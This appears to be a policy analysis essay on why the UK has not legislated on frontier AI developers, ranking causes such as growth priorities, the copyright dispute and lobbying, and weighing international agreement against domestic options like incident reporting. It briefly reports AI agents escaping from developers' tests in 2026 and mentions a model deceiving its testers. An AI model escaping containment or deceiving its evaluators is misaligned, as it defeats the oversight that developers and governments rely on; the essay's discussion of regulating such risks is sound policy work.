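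The order of events fits this explanation better than it fits American pressure. The government still had the same priority in July 2026. Before a peer asked when Britain would have AI regulation, the minister had told the House that the government was bringing forward a "regulation for growth Bill", according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: Legislation* (2026).

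But Critch and Luke describe Boris Johnson's and Rishi Sunak's governments as the cautious ones, and neither passed an AI law. Labour put its pledge of binding regulation in the growth chapter of its manifesto, so its leaders evidently thought regulation and growth were compatible. South Korea's government also wants growth, and it passed an AI law. The priority on growth explains why British ministers were never in a hurry to legislate, but it explains less well why they couldn't pass a short bill that would have cost a handful of companies very little.

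### Parliamentary time

Private members' bills on AI have failed partly for lack of parliamentary time, but time is probably not the main obstacle for the government. Parliament spent months of 2025 on the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which went back and forth between the two Houses because they disagreed about AI and copyright.

A government can introduce a bill that was not in the King's Speech, so ministers need not wait for the next one to legislate on AI. Lawyers writing on Mondaq expect no speech before late 2027, because the current session began only in May 2026. In October, ministers attached their clause on inspecting AI companies to a cyber security bill already before Parliament. Ministers control most of the parliamentary timetable, so a shortage of time mainly reflects what they consider urgent.

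### A bill that kept changing size

The best-documented delay came in June 2025, when ministers set aside the short testing bill to prepare a wider one that also covered copyright. By then two governments had failed to settle the copyright dispute. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Conservatives backed away in 2023 from plans to make copyright law friendlier to AI developers, and talks between technology companies and the creative industries on a voluntary code later collapsed.

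In late 2024 Labour tried again, proposing to let developers train models on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. The creative industries overwhelmingly rejected this, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026). In July 2026 a minister told peers that neither the creative industries nor the technology companies had supported the approach.

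Ministers tied a testing duty that most of the companies had already accepted voluntarily to the unresolved dispute over copyright. They may have felt they had little choice, because peers had just spent months trying to add copyright protections to the data bill and would probably have tried the same with a short AI bill.

The bill's scope was still unsettled in October 2025, when a witness told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the consultation was rumoured to have slipped into the new year. The witness expected a very narrow bill, which the government had described as being about "tomorrow's models, not today's", according to the UK Parliament transcript. Two months later Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said she expected no overarching bill in the next session.

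Canada's AI and Data Act grew in committee and died there. The EU's AI Act also grew during negotiations, but it passed. One difference is that EU bills, unlike Canadian ones, do not lapse when a legislative session ends.

The copyright dispute can explain about six months of the British delay, but not why the short bill was already late in early 2025 or why ministers did not bring it back after Kendall gave up on the larger one.

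### New ministers and a dismantled department

Three people have led on AI policy since the 2024 election. Peter Kyle was technology secretary until September 2025, when Kendall replaced him and Kanishka Narayan became the junior minister for AI. In July 2026 Andy Burnham broke up their department and promoted Narayan to a post shared between the Cabinet Office and a new business department.

The bill slipped twice under Kyle, who had publicly promised it. Kendall's arrival better fits the timing of the December 2025 decision, although she could have been following a policy already agreed with Downing Street. The upheaval of 2026 seems to have done little harm to the prospects for a law. Narayan stayed in charge of AI, which encouraged the Joint Committee on Human Rights to think its evidence was still useful, and three months later the government proposed its first statutory power over developers.

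### Regulators' money and expertise

Funding shortages affect how regulators apply existing law. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* describes a February 2026 hearing at which three regulators gave evidence. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, called resources the biggest obstacle. Her commission's budget has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which she said was equivalent to a 35% cut. The regulators thought they already had most of the powers they needed to deal with discrimination by AI, but they lacked the staff to look for problems before people complained.

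This is good evidence about enforcement, but it does little to explain the lack of a law for frontier developers. The short bill would have relied on the AI Security Institute, whose budget is roughly three times that of the equality commission.

Limited capacity inside government may have mattered more. In 2023 a Commons committee asked ministers to work out where existing law left gaps on AI. In February 2026 Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs its successor, asked Narayan whether anyone had done this. He had not seen a single analysis covering AI as a whole, according to the transcript in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Without one, the government will find it hard to draft a bill that fills the gaps. Narayan saw no significant obstacle to ratifying the Council of Europe's AI convention, but said the work required was "pretty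 extensive".

### What meeting records show about lobbying

The largest of several counts of meetings between the British government and technology companies is in *Revealed*, by the investigative news site Democracy for Sale. Between July and December 2024, ministers met executives from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft 90 times, and senior officials in two departments met them another 47 times. Ministers also held 24 meetings with two industry groups, for a total of 161. Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister “too cosy” with Google and Amazon* (2025) counted 15 meetings between Kyle and seven American companies in the first three months of 2025, up from ten in the previous quarter.

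These totals are too low because political advisers do not have to declare their meetings. Eastern Eye's *Starmer adviser Varun Chandra met US tech firms in private talks* reports the Guardian's finding that Chandra had 16 private meetings with the heads of large American technology companies.

Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026) has the longest series of lobbying data. It counts AI-related contacts with ministers in London and Edinburgh and members of the Scottish Parliament, which rose from 42 in 2022 to about eleven times as many in 2025. Some increase was inevitable, since few people had reason to lobby ministers about AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

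Meetings also show access, not necessarily influence. Kyle met Anthropic, Microsoft and Google separately on 6 and 7 January 2025, and his department's official list (DSIT, 2025) gives the purpose of each meeting as discussing the AI Opportunities Action Plan. The meetings probably had more to do with the government's interest in growth than with the bill. The department told reporters that it made "no apologies" for talking regularly to the industry.

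The most relevant document concerns a meeting on 24 July 2024, at which Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, agreed to act as a "sense check" from industry on the government's work on "AI opportunities, legislation and safety". A company that the bill would have bound therefore had an early chance to comment on it. But the King had read out the weaker wording a week earlier, and four months after the meeting Kyle was still promising a law within a year. Democracy for Sale did not report any request to drop the bill, but this is only weak evidence that nobody made one, because officials had heavily redacted many of the documents.

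The campaign group Spotlight on Corruption sent 40 freedom of information requests about policy on AI data centres. UA.News' *UK government held 137 meetings with businesses on data centres* reports that ministers and the most senior officials had met 137 businesses, two community groups and no environmental organisations. Despite the headline, 137 is the number of businesses, not meetings. The meetings concerned data centres rather than safety rules, but they suggest that ministers heard arguments from businesses more often than from community or environmental groups.

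### Lobbying in the EU, Canada and California

The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calculated in 2025 that digital companies were spending €151 million a year lobbying the EU, up from €113 million in 2023. The figures come from the companies' own declarations.

In 2023 Time magazine published a document in which OpenAI had argued to EU officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. Legislators later dropped wording that could have put all general-purpose systems in that category. This does not prove that OpenAI caused the change, because others, including the French government, were also pressing for lighter rules. The EU still passed the Act, which includes duties on OpenAI.

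In Canada, the industry minister said in September 2023 that the government had held more than 300 meetings about its AI bill. Critics complained that officials had listened mainly to businesses. Yet the amendments that followed made the bill stricter for companies that build general-purpose systems.

California's SB 1047 is the clearest case of a bill that failed after companies opposed it. The AI Now Institute, which campaigns for tougher rules, points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called regulation "essential" in 2023, and that the company was lobbying against the bill fifteen months later. The governor vetoed it and signed the lighter SB 53 a year later.

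In the EU and California, companies appear to have influenced what the law required but did not stop a law from passing. If lobbying worked the same way in Britain, the result would have been a weak law.

### Ministers and officials who join AI companies

Rishi Sunak, who decided against an AI law in 2023, became a paid adviser to Anthropic in 2025. ACOBA, the committee that vetted jobs for former ministers, examined the case in *Business Appointment Application* (2025). It noted that he had met the company once as prime minister, at a round table in May 2023, and that the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about Anthropic. It concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward for what he did in office.

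The committee was more worried about what he could do for Anthropic afterwards. Because governments were still arguing over how to regulate AI, the appointment could look like a way to buy access. Until July 2026, two years after he left office, the committee barred him from lobbying the British government for Anthropic, using his contacts on its behalf or contacting officials about its business. He said he would give his pay to a charity that he and his wife had founded.

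The dates support the committee's conclusion. Sunak set out his policy in March 2023, and he says Anthropic approached him only after he stepped down as leader of the opposition in late 2024. A general hope of working in technology is harder to rule out, but the same would be true of most politicians.

Matt Clifford, who wrote the action plan, took a job at Anthropic in 2026 while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in which she asked Narayan what checks the government had made. She was concerned about ARIA's independence and confidential information, and did not suggest that Clifford had written the plan to please a future employer.

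Spotlight on Corruption counted 38 ministers, senior civil servants and special advisers who moved to companies in the AI sector between July 2024 and September 2026, nine of them from the technology department. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many people left government in that time, or how many went to other industries. People who have worked on AI policy naturally look for work in AI, and governments also recruit from AI companies. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the human rights committee, fears that companies are hiring former senior figures to "water down much-needed regulation" (Bicer, 2026, *British politicians under scrutiny as many move into AI industry roles*). That risk is a reason for longer bans on lobbying, but there is no evidence so far that the prospect of a job changed the AI bill.

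### Why majorities for regulation have not produced a law

Surveys in several countries have found large majorities for regulating AI.

| Survey | Who answered, and when | What they were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute, UK | About 3,500 people, late 2024 | What would make them more comfortable with AI | 72% chose laws and regulations |
| Leger, Canada | About 1,500 people, August 2025 | Whether governments should regulate AI to ensure ethical and safe use | 85% agreed |
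| Gallup, United States | More than 3,000 adults, spring 2025 | Whether to keep rules on safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly | 80% agreed |

Few people would oppose "ethical and safe use", so the Canadian figure probably overstates support for any particular law. The British respondents chose from a list of things that might reassure them, and nobody asked them how soon they wanted a law or what it should contain. Gallup's question is the most useful because it mentioned a drawback, and the majority was still large.

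Advocates sometimes quote such figures without giving the survey question. In July 2026 a peer told ministers that nine in ten British people "clearly want" mandatory standards for AI. Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*, an opinion piece by a campaigner for an AI bill, quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that government policy is "increasingly out of step with public attitudes". They are right about the direction of public opinion, but none of the three questions in the table was about a duty to hand models over for testing.

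Voters can favour a law without caring enough about it to change their vote. The Financial Times, quoted by The Week, described Burnham as taking office with "kitchen-table issues" as his priority. The main parties have not competed over AI safety. Conservative and Labour governments both declined to legislate, so voters who wanted a law had no obvious reason to switch from one party to the other. Companies, however, have a strong interest in the details of regulation and employ people to follow them.

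This may be changing. Andrew McDonald of Politico, also quoted by The Week, thought Downing Street now felt it had to "show that it has a grip on the issue". If the government starts to lose votes over AI, the existing majorities will matter much more.

### Whether the incidents of summer 2026 moved policy

Safety laws often follow disasters. In 1937 a poisonous medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. In 2026 AI agents escaped from OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests, and Meta also reported an incident. The escaped agents killed nobody, but governments again had to decide whether to respond with safety laws.

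British ministers toughened their position on AI companies. In February, Narayan told MPs and peers that he saw no reason to change the AI Security Institute's legal status. In August he told Reuters that ministers would consider regulation if voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. By 12 October the government was warning that Britain could not rely on technology companies to police themselves (Koopman, 2026, *AI minister warns tech giants cannot be trusted to police themselves*), and the clause on inspections came the same month.

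In September, between the escapes and the October clause, Anthropic released a model without giving it to the British institute, and the White House reportedly asked companies to withhold other models from the institute. The clause fits this loss of access better than it fits the escapes, because it would give officials access to companies' products but, as reported, would not require developers to contain their agents. The incidents probably made the clause easier to propose, while the loss of access probably determined its content.

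The incidents had less effect on Burnham. Tom Ough of UnHerd thought the prime minister became "truly exercised" only after the cyberattack on the benefits department and the letter from the institute's directors, both in November. Burnham responded with a new AI Cabinet committee that he will chair, a review of government cyber defences and a proposed international agreement, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Ten days earlier, the government had answered the human rights committee's report without committing to an AI bill or to putting the institute on a statutory basis, as the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* notes.

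Australia's government reacted much more strongly. It had set its guardrails aside, but two months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Medicare, a public system most Australians depend on, it announced legal duties for frontier companies. The Europeans used an existing law to question the companies, while the American president obtained voluntary promises.

Shocks move policy, but how far depends partly on whether they affect people at home and on what legislation is already under way. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models, and the European Parliament added duties for their developers after ChatGPT was released. Britain had no AI bill to amend in 2026, so ministers used a cyber security bill instead.

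### Statistical studies

Comparing many countries statistically would be a better way to weigh these causes, but only two of the twenty jurisdictions that Josephine Schwab's team mapped have a law placing duties on AI providers across the economy. With two such cases and at least eight possible causes, almost any explanation could be made to fit. Stanford's count of AI-related laws would provide more variation, but it does not measure how strict the laws are.

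Researchers have had more success studying what organisations want. Jonas Tallberg, Magnus Lundgren and Johannes Geith, in *AI regulation in the European Union* (2024), analysed responses to the EU's public consultations on AI. All types of organisation supported some regulation. Businesses were less worried about AI than other groups and preferred looser rules, and this difference was larger in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. Respondents chose to take part, so they may not be representative, and the study explains preferences rather than laws. Still, the findings are a reason to expect stronger business resistance to regulation in Britain, which has one of Europe's largest AI sectors, than in a country with few AI companies.

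### The possibility that ministers meant what they said

Ministers may have thought a new law was unnecessary. Narayan made the fullest case for this in February 2026. He compared AI to the internet rather than to medicines, which need approval before sale. He argued that existing laws on privacy, equality and online safety already applied to AI, and that the institute could test models before release and help companies fix them. Where ministers found gaps, they sought powers to bring more chatbots under the Online Safety Act and made developers criminally liable for models able to create child sexual abuse material.

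His position was coherent, and others shared parts of it. The regulators who gave evidence that month mostly wanted money and coordination, and preferred a coordinating body to a single AI regulator. The institute still had early access to nearly all the leading Western models. Someone could honestly conclude from this that a law would add little.

The belief that existing law was sufficient does not seem to be a full explanation. Labour had promised the law in 2024, and ministers never said that the risks had turned out smaller than they had thought. A minister confident in existing law would also have had good reason to commission the gap analysis, which would have proved the point. Narayan was probably sincere, but the belief probably also suited a government that had other priorities.

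### Ranking the domestic causes

The table below ranks the causes by how strong the evidence is that each delayed or prevented a British law on frontier developers. Growth comes first because ministers themselves stated this priority and it applied throughout the period. The evidence for the change to a wider bill is equally direct, but that cause applies to only part of 2025. The table omits the summer incidents because they pushed the government towards a law.

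| Rank | Cause | Best evidence | What it does not explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Priority for growth | Ministers' plans and statements, 2023 to 2026 | Why ministers did not pass a short, cheap bill |
| 2 | A bill that grew to include copyright | Ministers replaced the short bill in June 2025 | Delays before June and after December 2025 |
| 3 | Sincere belief in existing rules and testing | Narayan's evidence, partly supported by regulators | The 2024 pledge and the missing gap analysis |
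| 4 | Little pressure from voters | Large majorities for regulation, but no party competition over it | How many votes the issue could move |
| 5 | Lobbying | Frequent, well-documented access to ministers | Whether any company changed the bill |
| 6 | New ministers and departments | Kendall ruled out a general bill three months after replacing Kyle | The earlier delays under Kyle |
| 7 | Limited staff and expertise | Regulators' testimony; no overall gap analysis | Why ministers did not use the well-funded institute |
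| 8 | Lack of parliamentary time | Long gaps between King's Speeches | Time found for other technology bills |

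## Law at home first or agreement abroad first

Andy Burnham wants other countries to agree on common principles before Parliament considers a law on frontier AI, though he does not oppose one. Two and a half years earlier, a Conservative government told Parliament nearly the opposite.

In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee reported on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It called for mandatory safety tests of high-risk models and said it would be "naïve" to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms. The technology secretary agreed in her reply of 17 April that Britain "should not delay domestic action while awaiting international consensus" (Donelan, 2024). Parliament published her letter on 2 May with the government's full response (UK Parliament, *Large language models*, 2023).

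Donelan gave that line as the reason the government had already empowered existing regulators to deal with AI risks, not as a promise of a law. In the full response, ministers accepted that developers of the most powerful systems might need "highly targeted binding requirements", but refused to rush to legislate before they understood the evidence.

Burnham is also acting at home, through the same regulators and the cyber security bill, though he told MPs that the bill does not fully address the wider challenges of AI, according to Business Quarter. The main change from the Conservatives is that he is holding back a dedicated law to wait for other countries rather than for evidence.

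### Why agreement might come first

The best argument for Burnham's order, with agreement abroad first, is that the models come from other countries. A cyberattack on a British hospital does the same damage whichever country's model the attackers used, and a British statute has little power over a laboratory in Beijing that does not sell in Britain. Rules shared by the whole G20 could cover that laboratory. They would also spare developers different duties in each market, and agreeing on them first would spare Parliament from rewriting its law if the G20 chose different definitions.

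Burnham also thinks Britain is well placed to negotiate. According to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026), he called it an "honest broker" because of its ties with the EU, the United States and China and the expertise of its AI Security Institute. Britain might find it harder to bring the United States to an agreement if it had just imposed its own rules on American companies.

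A G20 text has to satisfy the group's least willing member. G20 ministers all endorsed the Carolina Principles in September, but AI Central's *A Look At The Facts* attributes their unanimity to the text being non-binding and recommending that governments do less.

Britain has also stayed out of an existing Finnish-led declaration that calls for AI to remain under human control and for mandatory measures before release (Wingate, 2026, *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*). The Press Association reported that more than 20 countries supported it, including Germany, Canada and Ireland. Darren Jones, a former Labour cabinet minister, called these countries Britain's "natural allies". He thought the government had held back partly because its institute has special access to American models.

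Burnham answered that his G20 plan would bring such initiatives together. He has a point that a declaration without the United States and China leaves out most frontier developers. But Trump rejects any global scheme of control, so if Britain will sign only what the United States accepts, it may have to wait until he leaves office in January 2029.

### Why a law might come first

A national law doesn't need other countries' consent, and it could arrive sooner than an international agreement. The Lords committee thought a catastrophe, defined as more than 1,000 British deaths and tens of billions in damage, was unlikely within three years but could not rule it out. Those three years end in February 2027, nine months before the Manchester summit. Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months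 combined, according to IBTimes UK.

The committee also hoped that Britain's approach could set an example to the world, but there is little evidence that it could. Supporters of the EU's AI Act expected a "Brussels effect", in which companies and governments elsewhere adopt EU rules, as many did with its privacy law, the GDPR. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found few imitators beyond Peru. Only Canada and Brazil had drafted similar frameworks, and Canada's bill died in January 2025. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, concludes that the Act's influence abroad looks more like experimentalist governance, in which jurisdictions try out their own rules and learn from one another. Britain's market is much smaller than the EU's, so even fewer countries would probably copy its rules.

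The ozone treaties seem to give some support to agreement first, since a loose convention in 1985 led to binding limits two years later, although the United States had already banned most aerosol sprays containing ozone-depleting chemicals in 1978. The United States was also a leading producer of these chemicals, so its own law dealt with a large part of the problem, whereas Britain has no such position in AI.

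A better argument for legislating first is that many useful duties do not require other countries' agreement. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab's team accept that countries may need a treaty to decide which capabilities no model should have. A single country can still attach legal consequences to the testing and reporting it already does, and a later treaty could build on them. Britain could therefore require incident reports in 2027 and still negotiate in Manchester over which capabilities to ban.

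### Whether a middle-sized country can change a frontier model

Legislating first is worthwhile only if the law affects companies based elsewhere. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, argues that such laws barely constrain those companies. He thinks regulating foreign companies through a home market works best the first time, when mid-level officials can build up the rules before politicians notice. AI is now too prominent for that. A developer that finds a rule burdensome can use its own economic weight and appeal to the American government to get around it. Leicht also doubts that the disclosures under the EU's Code of Practice add much to what California's SB 53 already requires.

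He believes the attempt also has drawbacks. American opponents can dismiss safety rules as a European import, and a middle-sized country uses scarce bargaining power on a benefit that goes mostly to other countries. He would rather these governments prepared for AI's arrival by strengthening defences against misuse and protecting their workers' incomes. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, similarly argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

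This does not help Burnham's case either, because Leicht is even more sceptical of global agreements. He thinks the United Nations has no real power over an issue if a major power objects.

Leicht published his argument in January 2026, seven months before the EU could enforce its rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI and Anthropic have since answered the Commission's questions about their escaped agents. But the Commission has not yet ordered either company to do anything expensive, so his prediction remains untested. Other evidence is scarce because few middle powers regulate developers. Most already regulate deployment, as he recommends.

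Other writers disagree on the narrower question of whether a company can comply with one market's rules without changing what it sells elsewhere. In an April 2026 article summarised by Schwab's team, Joel Christoph contrasts AI regulation with the GDPR. Once companies had rebuilt their data systems to meet the privacy law, they had no reason to run a weaker version for other countries. With AI, he argues, the expensive part is the model, which can stay the same everywhere while the paperwork changes by country. He makes an exception for frontier models, because some rules may eventually require changes to the model itself.

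Writing in 2025 for the ILINA Program, an African AI safety group, Iradukunda argued that the safety measures in the Code of Practice already work this way, because they apply to the model, and customising it for each market would cost so much that signatories will follow the Code worldwide. One commitment in the Code supports this reading, since signatories promise to decide whether to continue developing a model based on its risks, and a company can't stop developing a model only for Europe.

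The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) expects that companies will have to meet some of the EU's rules by changing the model, because running a different version for each region often takes too much computing power. Some may then make the change everywhere, which the firm says Anthropic has already done. Others may release features late in Europe or not release them there at all.

Christoph and Iradukunda can both be right, because they describe different duties. A company can write a document for one country and vary the filters around a model by region, but training a separate model for one country is much harder to justify. A rule that requires changes to training will therefore either affect every customer or drive the company out of the market, depending partly on how much that market is worth.

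Britain's market is worth much less than the EU's, so Britain alone would probably find it easier to get developers to share information than to change their models. It has one advantage over most middle powers, which is that Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A British legal duty could therefore apply directly to people who build frontier models there, though Google might respond by moving the work.

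According to Tom Reed's summary of a podcast interview, Leicht has since proposed that allied democracies build their own frontier models, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years, to give middle powers more influence. They would then have a frontier developer subject to their own laws, but no British government has suggested spending that much.

### Four ways to narrow the gap

Ministers considering a law can draw on advice they received while Labour's short bill was still being prepared. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, wrote *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) with people from industry, universities and civil society. The institute has received large donations from the foundation of Larry Ellison, co-founder of Oracle, which rents computing power to AI developers. This is a possible conflict of interest when the institute advises against strict regulation,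 but the paper also supports binding duties on the best-resourced developers.

#### A legal basis for the AI Security Institute

The Tony Blair Institute wanted Parliament to make the AI Security Institute an independent body with its own statute. It cited the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which it thought had become less effective because the government never made the centre independent as intended. The change would cost little because the AI Security Institute already has staff and a budget. It would bind the government by stopping ministers from changing the AI Security Institute's remit without Parliament, but it would place no obligations on developers.

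The paper opposed making the institute a regulator, arguing that companies cooperate with it as a trusted technical body. The institute's loss of access in September 2026 shows that trust is not always enough, but it does not disprove the argument, because the reported cause was a White House request rather than fear of regulation. Parliament could keep testing and enforcement separate. The paper's model is the National Data Guardian, an independent adviser that issues guidance on health data while the ICO holds the enforcement powers. Similarly, the institute could report a dangerous result to a regulator with the power to act.

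#### Incident reporting

A useful reporting duty specifies who receives the report, what triggers it, when it is due and what happens if a company fails to send it. Only three provisions in the dataset compiled by Schwab's team state both a deadline and a consequence. Britain's only provision in this area calls for firms to have reporting procedures but does not require them to report anything.

Reporting serious incidents is probably the least burdensome duty to impose on developers, because California and the EU already require it of the largest ones. Britain could accept the same documents. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) describes laboratories choosing between a compliance package for Europe alone and one that other regulators can also use. A British promise to accept the EU version would make the shared package more attractive.

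Ministers could also introduce incident reporting quickly by extending the cyber security bill's 24-hour reporting rule to frontier developers. However, a cyber bill may not be able to cover some incidents, such as a model deceiving its testers without breaking into anything. Reports would also help with the defensive work Leicht recommends, because hospitals and banks could prepare for attacks that officials had heard about.

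India's guidelines propose an incident database that carries no threat of punishment, so that companies will report more openly. Britain could avoid discouraging reports by punishing companies for hiding an incident but not for reporting one.

#### Turning voluntary commitments into law

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to assess their models' risks, set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they would stay below them, and plan what to do if a model exceeded one. A law based on these promises would come closest to fulfilling Labour's pledge, because it would bind the companies Labour had in mind.

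The Tony Blair Institute supported making the commitments binding but warned against copying them into an act, since some would be hard to enforce as written. It wanted Parliament to set principles and leave details such as thresholds and testing methods to expert bodies. Ministers would still have to decide who would enforce the law. The contributors had not agreed whether to create a new regulator at once or give ministers interim powers, so making the commitments binding would probably take longer than incident reporting. It might also make companies more cautious about what they promise at future summits.

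#### A law that starts when other countries act

Parliament could pass duties now and delay their start until other countries had adopted similar ones. Britain would then have a law ready without putting its companies at a disadvantage. The Council of Europe's AI convention similarly binds nobody until five parties have ratified it.

A law that takes effect only when certain conditions are met can remain unused. The UK's Easter Act 1928 would fix the date of Easter, but ministers have to consider the churches' views before it takes effect, and no government has ever brought it into force. If many countries made their AI laws depend on one another's, perhaps none would go first.

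Whether the law ever took effect would therefore depend on the trigger Parliament chose. If the trigger were two other G20 members requiring frontier developers to assess their models' risks, the EU and South Korea would already satisfy it, but if those two had to be the United States and China, the law might never take effect.

#### Comparing the options

| Option | Cost to the state | Speed | Whom it would bind | Effect on Labour's pledge |
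|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for the institute | Low, as it already has a budget | Moderate; needs a bill, but little technical detail | The government | None |
| Incident reporting | Low to moderate; someone has to read and compare the reports | Fastest, if ministers use the cyber security bill | Frontier developers selling in Britain | Partial |
| Voluntary commitments made law | Highest, as it needs an enforcer | Slowest to draft | The few largest developers | Would largely fulfil it |
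| Law that starts when others act | Low until it starts | Depends on the trigger | Nobody at first, then frontier developers | None until it starts |

Incident reporting looks worth adopting in Britain without waiting for the G20. It would give officials information they cannot currently demand, and a company already reporting to California would have little reason to leave the British market over it. The case for the wider law is less certain, because a company might delay a model's British release to avoid it, and British hospitals and businesses would then have to wait. But Labour accepted some of this risk when it promised binding regulation, so ministers who now think the risk too great should tell voters that they have dropped the pledge.
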